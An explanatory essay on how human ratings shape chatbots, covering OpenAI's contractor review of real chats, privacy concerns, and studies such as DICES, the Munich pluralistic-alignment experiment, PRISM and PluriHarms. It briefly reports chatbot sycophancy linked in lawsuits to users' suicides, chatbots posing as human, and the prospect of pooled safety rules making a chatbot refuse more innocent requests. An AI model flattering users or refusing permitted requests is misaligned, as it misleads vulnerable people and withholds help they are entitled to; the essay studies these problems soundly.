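By 2026 OpenAI was using paid reviewers to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported from leaked documents that the company was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts and rate answers to them. Cox noted that several lawsuits blame GPT-4o's sycophancy in part for users' suicides. GPT-4o stayed in use after the rollback, so these claims are not evidence about the withdrawn update in particular.

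A reviewer reads a prompt, which may include a whole conversation, and summarises what the user seems to want. The reviewer then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT answers. Under one guide, the writing should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Reviewers also check for sycophancy, condescension, emojis and stock AI phrasing, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). They mark down answers in which the chatbot pretends to be human, for example by starting a sentence with "as a chef, I like to".

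Unlike the user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, these reviewers can compare several answers and have no stake in the user's plan to resign, so praise for the plan should tempt them less. Their instructions also include the question that OpenAI had not asked its experts in 2025. But like the InstructGPT raters, they apply the company's standards and do not represent the public.

One reviewer told 404 Media that the instructions keep changing and often contradict each other, so two careful reviewers could disagree because they had learned different versions of the rules. Reviewers also flag only obvious factual mistakes, so they may not notice when a chatbot agrees with a user's plausible but false belief, although other teams may check accuracy. The job pays more than $50 an hour, which suggests that OpenAI values the judgments, even though the reviewer called the work "very rote".

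### The privacy objection

People tell ChatGPT things they would not tell a stranger, and in some of the prompts Cox saw, users asked the chatbot to keep what they wrote secret. The reviewers don't see usernames. OpenAI said it first runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Reviewers sometimes also see a summary of the user's earlier conversations, which may include where the person lives. According to the guides, reviewers should report any personal information they find.

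404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer until after the story was published, when it pointed to a help page. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, argues that removing names does not settle the legal question in Europe. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that a company must inform people when it collects their data, even if the eventual recipient cannot identify them. In the United States, two users filed a proposed class action on September 16, 2026, alleging that OpenAI had misled them about their privacy (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

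OpenAI's policy allows a limited number of authorised staff and service providers to see users' content to improve its models, subject to confidentiality rules. Anthropic also uses human reviewers for users who have switched on a setting, and Google tells users of its Gemini chatbot that people review some saved chats. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information its contractors see but allows them some access for personalisation work.

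Better privacy controls can make feedback less representative. OpenAI may use consumer conversations unless the user opts out, so reviewers probably see too few prompts from people who guard their privacy. Anthropic requires users to opt in, which may narrow the group of users further. Developers should not assume that the remaining prompts cover everyone's needs, but this does not justify reading people's conversations without their knowledge.

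### What users notice that models miss

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found a good reason for developers to keep using feedback from users after the GPT-4o episode, rather than let AI systems judge the answers instead. They planted faults in answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by deleting an essential detail or swapping cause and effect. They then asked two models to improve the answers, with and without simulated feedback from a user explaining how to fix the fault. They repeated the test with real complaints that people had made during conversations.

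| Model and type of fault | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, planted faults | 86% | 96% |
| Smaller model, planted faults | 43% | 78% |
| Larger model, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

Telling a model only that its answer was wrong, which is close to what a thumbs-down conveys, still helped. In a smaller test on planted faults, it raised the larger model's success rate by 3.4 percentage points and the smaller model's by 10.3. These gains were about a third of those from a full explanation.

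AI judges often failed to recognise the improvement. The researchers selected real cases in which only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model to choose between the two answers. It chose the corrected answer in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. The judge tended to favour changes in style over substance, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that models struggle to detect faults they could not have fixed themselves. A company that replaced users' complaints with AI ratings would therefore risk missing the problems it most needed to hear about.

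The figures for real complaints are less certain than those for planted faults. An AI system judged whether each problem had been fixed, and on real complaints its judgments agreed only weakly with a person's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted faults). The models used the feedback to revise individual answers and were not trained on it.

The study excluded praise, so it is evidence for using complaints as feedback, but not for training on thumbs-up. OpenAI also said that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer could use thumbs-down ratings to find answers worth investigating, without rewarding the chatbot for every thumbs-up. Someone would still have to read those answers, because users also give a thumbs-down to true statements they don't like.

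Developers must then decide which complaints should change the chatbot for everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an AI model to make this decision, and it kept 47.9% of the real complaints and set aside the rest as personal. In their example of a personal complaint, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should have been vegan, which is no reason to give everyone a vegan recipe. A person who reviewed 165 of the model's decisions agreed with 86% of them. Complaints from a small group, such as the speakers of a dialect, are harder to classify. The model could set one aside as personal even though the same mistake would affect everyone in the group.

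## The Munich experiment: models trained on different groups' ratings

When groups of people disagree about what a good answer is, a developer can't easily decide which complaints should change a chatbot for everyone. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues, based partly at the Technical University of Munich, trained separate versions of the same models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black people. They also compared five ways of combining conflicting ratings.

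### Do groups judge safety differently?

Google built a dataset called DICES to study differences in how people perceive safety. *DICES Dataset* (2023) argues that much of the earlier work on safety had neglected differences between populations. In the DICES conversations, people tried to provoke a chatbot, and a large and varied group of raters judged whether its last reply was safe. The raters looked for five kinds of problem, which *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) lists as harm, bias, misinformation, politics and violations of safety policy.

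One part of DICES has 350 conversations, each with ratings from 123 people and a reference label from safety experts. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate people, reports that 173 raters from the United States and India judged the 990 conversations in the other part, giving an average of 72 responses to each question. Groups this large make minority opinions visible. An opinion that 10% of people hold would have about 12 supporters among 123 raters, but a group of three has a 73% chance of including nobody who holds it.

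The raters often disagreed. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) gives an agreement score of only 0.24 out of a possible 1 for the 350 conversations. To find out what lay behind the disagreement, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, worked out the rules that raters seemed to follow:

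1. They drew up a list of concepts relevant to safety, such as "false factual claims presented as true" and "model: changing the subject", and had a language model mark which ones each conversation contained.
2. For each rater or group, a program searched for combinations of concepts that predicted the label "unsafe". One matching combination was enough to make a reply unsafe, and every other reply counted as safe.
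3. They compared two sets of rules and looked for any that appeared in only one.

To check the method, the researchers told one AI judge to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The method recovered both instructions from the judges' labels alone.

On DICES, the method showed differences between generations and between education levels. In one conversation, a user argues that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot talks warmly about the wonders of nature, then changes the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggests tea for a cough. Raters with college degrees labelled this unsafe, perhaps because it resembles medical advice, while those with a high school education or less labelled it safe.

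Other disagreements came from the task. Some raters marked a reply as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although their instructions were to judge only the chatbot. Others thought the chatbot should have challenged the user instead of changing the subject, a question the instructions left open. Better training for raters would fix the misreading, and clearer instructions would settle what counts as an adequate reply, but neither would remove a real difference in values.

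Oesterling and colleagues then compared each group's rules with rules fitted to the overall majority vote. Most groups had rules that identified replies the group considered unsafe but the majority considered safe. Training a model on the majority's labels would leave out these objections. The rules explained fewer of the disagreements for women, White raters, Generation Z and people with degrees. These were the largest groups in their categories, so their rules were already close to the majority's.

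Of the views that majority voting discards, the method can find only objections to replies the majority accepts, because its rules give reasons to call a reply unsafe but never reasons to call it safe. It would miss a group that accepts something the majority condemns, such as the dialect speakers whose greeting sounds like an insult to others. The researchers suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's, so that a system flags anything that any group considers harmful. That would protect more people from harm, but a chatbot trained this way would probably also refuse more innocent requests. Each group's rules also come from a majority vote within the group, which hides disagreement among its members.

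### How much a rater's background predicts

Groups can differ in their average ratings even when a person's group is a poor predictor of how that person will rate. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) measured both in several datasets of safety ratings. Adding raters' demographics to a statistical model improved its fit in all but two datasets, which is strong evidence that group differences exist. But demographics reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only 5.25% on average, so most of the variation in strictness between raters is unrelated to the traits in these surveys.

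A share of 5% is small but not negligible. Suppose one trait with two equally large groups accounted for all of it, and strictness followed a bell curve. A random member of the stricter group would then be stricter than a random member of the other about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical. A developer who replaced one group with the other would notice a change in the average rating, but would often be wrong when guessing one person's rating from their group.

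The answer also depends on the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* reports that demographics predicted little in DICES but much more in a larger dataset of toxicity ratings, where age mattered most. The DICES result is compatible with the group rules Oesterling and colleagues found in the same dataset, because two groups can object to different replies and still be equally strict overall.

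The clearest case of groups rating alike is in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, by Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026). They wrote 2,262 dilemmas of the kind people bring to a chatbot, such as whether a manager who fears layoffs should admit it to an anxious team. For each dilemma, ten raters from a pool of 550, mostly American or British, chose between two actions. One action showed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness, and the other showed its opposite. Women chose the empathetic action 41% of the time and men 43%, and the sexes differed by at most one percentage point on the other three traits. The largest gap between age groups was six points, on empathy, which people under 35 chose more often than those aged 45 to 54.

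These results concern personal advice rather than safety, and they are averages over many dilemmas. If two groups each chose the empathetic action in 42 of 100 dilemmas, they could have chosen it in the same 42 dilemmas or in 42 entirely different ones. In the second case, they would disagree about 84 dilemmas and still have the same average.

Group differences may be strongest when a text concerns the group itself. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, cites research in which raters were significantly more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial identity. A survey that averages over all topics would dilute such an effect. The Munich experiment covered a single topic, gender, so differences between women and men had a good chance of appearing.

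### How the experiment worked

Ali and colleagues took prompts about gender from three public collections, including BeaverTails, and used a small language model without safety training to answer them. To vary the answers, they sometimes told the model to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, or to focus on equality. When asked why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid, the model gave reasons as if the insult were true. The researchers selected 1,761 prompt-answer pairs and translated them into German.

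Between September 2024 and January 2025, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five pairs. For each pair, they said on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the answer was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, helpful, and stereotypically biased. This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality. Payments to the raters totaled about $6,000.

The researchers aimed for a balanced sample and recruited almost equal numbers of women and men, and of Americans and Germans. The sample was less balanced by age, race and politics. About 73% of the raters were 40 or younger, 68% were White and 13% were Black. About 54% called themselves liberal or rather liberal, and 19% conservative or rather conservative.

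The researchers had already removed about a quarter of the raters they recruited, for failing attention checks, finishing in less than five minutes or giving all five qualities the same rating. Someone who strongly agrees that an answer is both toxic and helpful probably isn't reading carefully, but someone who chooses "neutral" five times might be giving their real opinion.

Raters gave different scores in 85.3% of cases, but this figure counts any difference, including one between "agree" and "strongly agree". Three people who all hesitated between those two options and chose by tossing a coin would disagree 75% of the time, so the figure doesn't show that people held opposing views of most answers.

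### How the groups' ratings differed

The researchers estimated the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. They report the differences as percentages, such as men rating answers as 18% less toxic than women did. These percentages are changes in odds, which are easy to mistake for changes in the number of people. The last column of the table converts one to the other for an answer on which the comparison group is evenly split.

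| Group and comparison group | Quality | Change in odds | Share agreeing, if 50% of the comparison group agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxic | −18% | 45% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotypically biased | −21% | 44% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotionally aware | +27% | 56% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitive and open | +28% | 56% |
| Black raters, compared with White raters | Emotionally aware | +44% | 59% |
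| Black raters, compared with White raters | Sensitive and open | +58% | 61% |
| Aged 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpful | −41% | 37% |

So when half of the women call an answer toxic, about 45% of otherwise similar men do. The difference is real, but women and men would still agree about most answers.

The table contains all seven statistically significant differences out of the 70 that the researchers tested. Chance alone would produce three or four at the usual threshold. Some of the seven, including Black raters' higher scores for sensitivity, are too strong to be likely results of chance, but the two involving conservatives are less certain. Living in Germany rather than the United States made no significant difference to any of the five qualities, and Black and White raters gave almost identical scores for toxicity.

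### Models trained on one group's ratings

The raters had scored each answer separately, so the researchers created preference data by treating higher-rated answers as preferred and lower-rated ones as rejected. They then used DPO to train seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all versions without the usual safety restrictions. In each comparison, the two groups contributed equal numbers of ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged the trained models' answers.

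| Training ratings | Quality judged | Average difference across seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals rather than conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White rather than Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women rather than men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

GPT-4o-mini scored each answer 0 or 1 for emotional awareness, so a difference of 0.049 means about five more answers in a hundred scored 1. Toxicity scores ran from 0 to 1 in finer steps, and a difference of 0.035 would be hard to notice in conversation. All three differences were statistically significant.

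Relative to the overall effect of training, the choice of raters mattered more for emotional awareness than for toxicity. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, and the gap between the women's and men's models was only about a seventh of that. Training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings raised that score by 0.083. The emotional awareness gaps of 0.049 and 0.046 were more than half of that increase, though small in absolute terms.

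Conservatives and Black raters had given the answers higher scores for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. One possible reason is that people who consider most answers emotionally aware give a model fewer contrasts to learn from. Another is that GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness much as liberal and White raters do. Santurkar and colleagues found that an earlier OpenAI model matched liberals' opinions better than conservatives', but nobody has shown that the same is true of GPT-4o-mini's judgments of empathy.

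The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Two human experts checked 50 of the judge's scores and agreed with 85% on average, which suggests that the scores are reasonable but not that conservatives or Black raters would accept them. In a fairer test, members of each group would judge all the models without knowing whose ratings had trained them. If conservatives preferred the model trained on conservatives' ratings, its lower score would reflect only a difference between GPT-4o-mini's scoring and their preferences.

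Members of the same group also disagreed about toxicity. Agreement scores within groups ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black raters. A model trained on women's ratings therefore learns an average of conflicting judgments rather than a view that women share.

### Five ways of handling disagreement

In another experiment, Ali and colleagues used everyone's toxicity ratings and varied only the rule for combining them. The reductions in toxicity come from their results, and the number of labels is calculated from the size of the dataset.

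| Rule | What reaches the model | Approximate number of labels | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Every rater's score | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average | The mean score, rounded to the nearest of the five points | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common score, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One random rating | A single rater's score | 1,761 | 0.146 |
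| Full consensus | Only pairs on which every rater gave the same score | 260 | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and about six times as much as requiring consensus did. The researchers conclude that disagreement among raters is informative, that this "noise" may be essential for safety, and that "inclusive approaches enhance safety outcomes". If that were right, developers would not have to choose between a safer chatbot and a more representative one.

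The weak result for consensus is poor evidence for this, because the rule leaves so little training data. Raters agreed completely on only about 15% of the 1,761 pairs, so the model trained on consensus had roughly 260 labels, about a twentieth as many as the model trained on every rating. The researchers acknowledge in their supplement that consensus leaves fewer examples. They compared the demographic groups on datasets of equal size but did not do the same for the rules. The consensus pairs are also unusual. Two raters are more likely to agree completely than four, and people agree more easily on answers that are plainly vile or harmless, which may teach a model little about the difficult cases in between.

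The researchers could have tested the two explanations by training another model on 260 pairs chosen at random. If that model also reduced toxicity by only about 0.039, the size of the dataset would explain the result. If it did much better, the disputed pairs would contain something that the undisputed ones lack.

Neither dataset size nor preserved dissent can explain why averaging beat majority voting. Both methods leave one label per pair, and an average hides dissent as thoroughly as a vote does. For example, scores of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three scores of 3. Averaging still achieved about 95% of the reduction that came from keeping every rating.

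A simpler explanation is that averaging cancels some of the raters' random error. Suppose a typical person would give an answer a toxicity score of 4, and three raters give it 5, 4 and 2. The mean is 3.67, which rounds to 4. Majority voting has no winner here, so it picks one of the three scores at random, and the model trains on a 2 a third of the time. Such ties must have been common, because pairs had an average of only 3.1 raters, who could choose from five options. When a pair had just two raters and they disagreed, majority voting always picked one of their scores at random. That would explain why it did hardly better than using one random rating.

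The experiment therefore supports the modest recommendation that developers with a few ratings per answer use all of them and keep the answers on which people differ. It provides much weaker evidence about majority voting among dozens of raters, where ties are rare, and it doesn't show that the dissenting raters noticed dangers others had missed. Keeping the individual ratings reduced toxicity by only 0.013 more than averaging them, even though the model was trained on three times as many labels.

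The claim that inclusion improves safety also fits poorly with the experiment on demographic groups. A developer who cared only about lowering the toxicity scores that GPT-4o-mini assigns would use women's ratings and discard men's. To raise the scores it assigns for emotional awareness, the developer would leave out conservatives and Black raters. There have to be other reasons for including those groups, such as their right to a say or their knowledge of harms that these scores don't measure.

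### Rating scales and training methods

Toxicity also fell less when the five-point ratings were converted to a coarser scale. The reduction was 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with a yes-or-no scale. Developers who convert ratings to yes-or-no may therefore lose useful information. However, the yes-or-no version also left out the neutral ratings, so its smaller reduction may again be partly due to having fewer examples.

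In this experiment, the choice of training method mattered more than whether the raters were women or men. The researchers compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that draws several answers from the model and rewards those that score above their average. When they trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. This was one test on one small dataset, so it does not show that DPO is generally better.

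Training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as training on ratings of emotional awareness. The models may have learned to be pleasant in general more than they learned each quality separately. They also had more to learn than usual, because they began without safety restrictions and faced provocative prompts. A commercial chatbot would already avoid most of the toxic answers, so any of these choices could make less difference. Both countries are wealthy and Western, and raters elsewhere might disagree more sharply about gender.

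### What majority voting discards

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that averaging suppresses minority opinions just as majority voting does, and that the losses add up across preferences. If opinion splits 70 to 30 on how formal, how detailed and how chatty an answer should be, and the three preferences are unrelated, only about a third of users are in the majority on all three. The other two thirds get an answer that goes against at least one of their preferences. The paper proposes training models on individual preferences instead. This is an argument rather than an experiment. The good results for averaging in the Munich data don't refute it, because toxicity scores don't measure whether users got the style they wanted.

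In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what is lost by choosing a single winning response. They gave 20 Malaysians prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people saw each prompt with three candidate responses and marked each response as acceptable or not, rather than picking a favourite. The researchers' example of why this matters is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be given as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

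For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses had majority support. A rule that keeps only the most popular response would discard the others, and in 44 cases it would have to break a tie. In one example, someone asks about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three raters accepted a practical answer, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against the person's career.

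The 79% figure mainly reflects how often raters accepted responses. They accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If every acceptance had been an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported responses, almost exactly what the researchers found. Discarding a response also doesn't always silence a group, since a person who accepts both answers loses little by receiving either. The loss is serious only when some people find the winning answer unacceptable. The study did not train a model, and it assigned prompts without regard to raters' ethnicity or region, so it can't show how often a particular community suffers that loss.

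The finding does expose a weakness in forced choices. Raters who must pick a winner will pick one even when they think both answers are fine, just as raters using Anthropic's form picked a preferred answer when both were bad. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that a choice between two answers can't record the conditions people attach to their preferences. Some people want a chatbot to avoid a behaviour unless the user asks for it, and others want the behaviour to depend on the user's age. The paper also found that people sometimes picked the answer with more errors, although they asked for truthfulness more often than any other value.

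Keeping raters' disagreement in the data does not always help. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) used HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three raters as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained one classifier on majority votes and another on soft labels that recorded how the raters split. A third classifier predicted each rater's label separately and then averaged the predictions.

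| Training method | Accuracy where raters agreed | Accuracy where raters disagreed | Average confidence when wrong about hate versus offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| Separate predictions for each rater | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

Neither alternative improved accuracy on the disputed posts. The test is hard for them because it counts the majority's label as correct, so a classifier that had learned a minority's view would score lower. The alternatives did make the classifiers less confident when they were wrong. A moderation system could use low confidence to send disputed posts to a person, so soft labels may be useful even when they don't change the predicted label. The classifiers were small models that only label text, and a chatbot trained on the same information might behave differently.

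The raters also highlighted the words that led to their decisions. Even when two people disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, they usually highlighted many of the same words, and sometimes exactly the same ones. They had evidently read the post properly but had different thresholds for calling it hateful, much as Yeh and colleagues found in Anthropic's data.

When opinions are mixed, the choice of voting rule can decide the winner. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) simulated juries with the values of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries and had them rank answers to questions about gender equality and marriage. Four voting rules produced the same winner in five of the six votes by juries from a single century. With a jury drawn from all three centuries, two rules produced one winner and two produced another on both questions. Counting first choices favoured one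 answer, and giving points for every place in the ranking favoured another. The jurors were simulations, so the result isn't evidence about real public opinion, but it shows that the answer raters prefer as a group may depend on which voting rule a developer picks.

Even if a rule preserved every opinion, the chatbot might not express them all. Taubenfeld and colleagues put their dilemmas to 25 language models, 20 times each. When people were evenly split between the two actions, a typical model still recommended the same one more than 90% of the time. The study did not trace this to any stage of training, but a weak penalty could be responsible, as in the coffee and tea example.

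Some raters also withhold their disagreement before anyone aggregates the ratings. Munir and colleagues describe data workers with insecure jobs who give the answer they think the client wants, because an honest but unusual answer could cost them money. Their ratings would look like agreement under any of the five aggregation rules that the Munich team compared. A developer who wants ratings to include dissent would have to stop penalising raters for it, which conflicts with the common practice of judging them by how often they agree.

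## PRISM: the effect of removing inconsistent raters

A developer who keeps every dissenting rating assumes that the ratings express opinions people actually hold. Researchers have tested that assumption on PRISM, a public dataset meant to record disagreement about chatbots' answers, and on PluriHarms, a smaller public dataset.

### What PRISM contains

For *The PRISM Alignment Project* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. They used Prolific, a marketplace for online research participants, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and paid them £9 an hour.

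Participants first completed a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a chatbot. The researchers then asked each participant to have six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The website recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model.

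Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, the researchers gave no guidance on what made an answer good. They published each participant's ratings linked to a pseudonymous profile, so outsiders can see what kinds of people liked which answers. For the United Kingdom and the United States, they recruited samples of at least 300 people matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity.

The rest of the world is less well covered. About three-quarters of the participants were born in Europe, North America, Australia or New Zealand, and only 4% in Asia. Of the 50 born in the Middle East, 47 came from Israel. About 65% of all participants were White and 59% had a degree. Almost everyone wrote in English. All participants were online workers, who may differ from the public in ways that matching by age, gender and ethnicity doesn't correct. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge these limits and warn that even the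 two national samples are too small to be representative on unmeasured traits.

### How the choice of raters changes the best model

In the first of three case studies, the researchers tested whether different people raise different subjects. A program sorted most of the opening messages into 22 topics, and the researchers looked for links between the topics and participants' age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth. Of 638 possible links, 73 were statistically significant at a threshold where chance alone would produce about six. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and people from almost every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. When raters write the prompts, the choice of raters therefore affects which subjects enter the data. But people from different backgrounds also asked many of the same questions.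 For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

For the next case study, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues ranked the 21 models by how often each one's opening answers beat the others'. Cohere's Command came first overall and GPT-4 came ninth. The published version of *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* reports how far some models moved in the ranking when only one region's ratings counted.

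| Model | Rank with all participants | Rank with one region's participants |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 2nd | 6th (born in the United States) |
| Llama 2 7B | 7th | 14th (born in Asia) |
| Mistral 7B | 14th | 7th (born in Africa) |

These shifts in ranking are poor evidence of regional tastes. PRISM has only 60 participants born in Asia and 118 born in Africa, 91 of them in South Africa. When the researchers drew random groups of 100 people from the whole pool, the rankings also shifted considerably, especially in the middle of the table. Llama's fall of seven places could therefore be partly due to chance. A developer who relies on a hundred raters faces the same problem, because a different hundred might well have chosen another model.

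Scores also depended on the subject of the conversation. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations and worse in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Refusing to engage lowered an answer's score by about nine points, and saying something like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered it by about two. These features, together with length and formatting, explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

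In the last case study, a small group chose a model for everyone else. The researchers repeatedly drew groups from the US sample, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and checked how other people had rated that model. Groups of 10 or 20 picked a worse model more often than groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 men tended to pick models that suited everyone else less well than those picked by representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 White people picked models that suited the whole population slightly better than the representative groups' picks did, but left non-White people worse off. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the White groups' picks and missed the loss to non-White people.

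No group of raters would have picked a model that suited most people, because even the most popular model in the US sample won only 45% of the opening rounds in which it appeared. It would have won about 25% if all four answers had been equally good. The experiment involved choosing among finished models, so it doesn't show what would happen if a model were trained on each group's ratings.

### Ratings without a settled preference

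These case studies take the ratings at face value. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings do not express a settled preference, and that developers should check whether ratings do so before deciding how to combine them.

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, often gave unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later researchers found that people often form a judgment only when asked for it, and that the wording of the question affects that judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but they are more concerned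 about questions of value and harm.

They divide responses into four kinds. In each example, one person rated the same answer more than once.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example from PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
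| Measurement artifact | Confusion, inattention or a faulty form | 47 and 1 for a reply that merely repeated the user's message |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though it may not yet be firm | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing that people who lead insurrections aren't good people |

The reply about Kanye West could seem balanced or evasive, so a person might give it both scores in good faith, depending on which quality they noticed each time. The repeated message was plainly a failure, and the person who gave it 47 had probably not read it properly.

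To tell the four kinds apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose tests of consistency:

- Over time: the person rates the same item again later. Large changes suggest a non-attitude.
- Across wordings: the person rates two versions of the same request. Large differences suggest a constructed preference.
- Across orders: the person sees the same answers in a different order. A changed choice suggests carelessness.
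- Across items: the person rates different items that involve the same value. Unrelated ratings suggest that the person has no coherent position, or only an unsettled one.

A rater with a firm, genuine preference should pass all four, but so would a rater who always understands the question differently from everyone else. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be consistent while rating different things. Finding such differences requires interviews or statistical comparisons between groups.

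### How often raters contradicted themselves

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in which one person had given very similar items scores at least 15 points apart. They found 136 among 683 pairs, or 20%. In 71 of these, the prompts or the answers differed, so some of the score differences may have been justified. In 44 cases, the prompt, answer and model were all the same. They classified 25 of these 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference.

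The researchers selected these 44 cases for being contradictory, so the 57% figure doesn't estimate how many ratings overall are non-attitudes. Kirk and colleagues had separately checked people who rated the same answer to the same prompt twice. The two scores typically differed by only 1 point, but the average difference was 5.8, evidently because most people were consistent and a few large swings raised the average. These repeats arose by accident, mostly within a task that took about 70 minutes, so they don't show whether people would give the same ratings a month later.

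The classification also depended on the researchers' judgment of what a person could plausibly care about. They labelled all 18 contradictions about greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, because they could think of no reason to prefer one polite greeting to another. But PRISM showed the opening answers in groups of up to four. A rater might reasonably give a plain greeting 100 beside three strange replies and much less beside a warmer one. The score would then be unstable even though the comparison was sensible, and RLHF usually trains on comparisons.

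Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms for the test across wordings. To build it, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 62,612 prompts in graded steps from benign to clearly harmful, then selected 150, most of them borderline. The same 100 people in the United States rated every prompt for harm from 0 to 100. Men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ratings, while people with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ones. Traits like these alone explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings.

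Nobody rated the same PluriHarms prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of seven pairs of similar prompts. They considered three pairs equivalent, but in 16.7% of cases a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be more harmful, but in 7.9% of cases a person rated the supposedly less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher.

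A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, and some of those decisions are debatable. For example, one prompt asks which household items people use to injure themselves and adds that the user wants to avoid the risks. The researcher judged this less harmful than a similar question without the explanation. A rater who suspected the explanation was an excuse could reasonably disagree.

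Li and colleagues provide some evidence that the ratings are not just noise. They used GPT-4.1 to predict each person's ratings of 50 prompts. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average when it was given that person's ratings of the other 100 prompts, compared with about 25 when it was given the group's average ratings instead. A person's other ratings would not help if everyone answered at random. Some of the improvement may come from habits, such as rarely using the top of the scale, rather than opinions about harm.

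### The filter that changed the harm labels

In their summary, Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. Both figures come from PluriHarms, not PRISM, and the shift was towards "harmful". Both appear to overstate the filter's effect.

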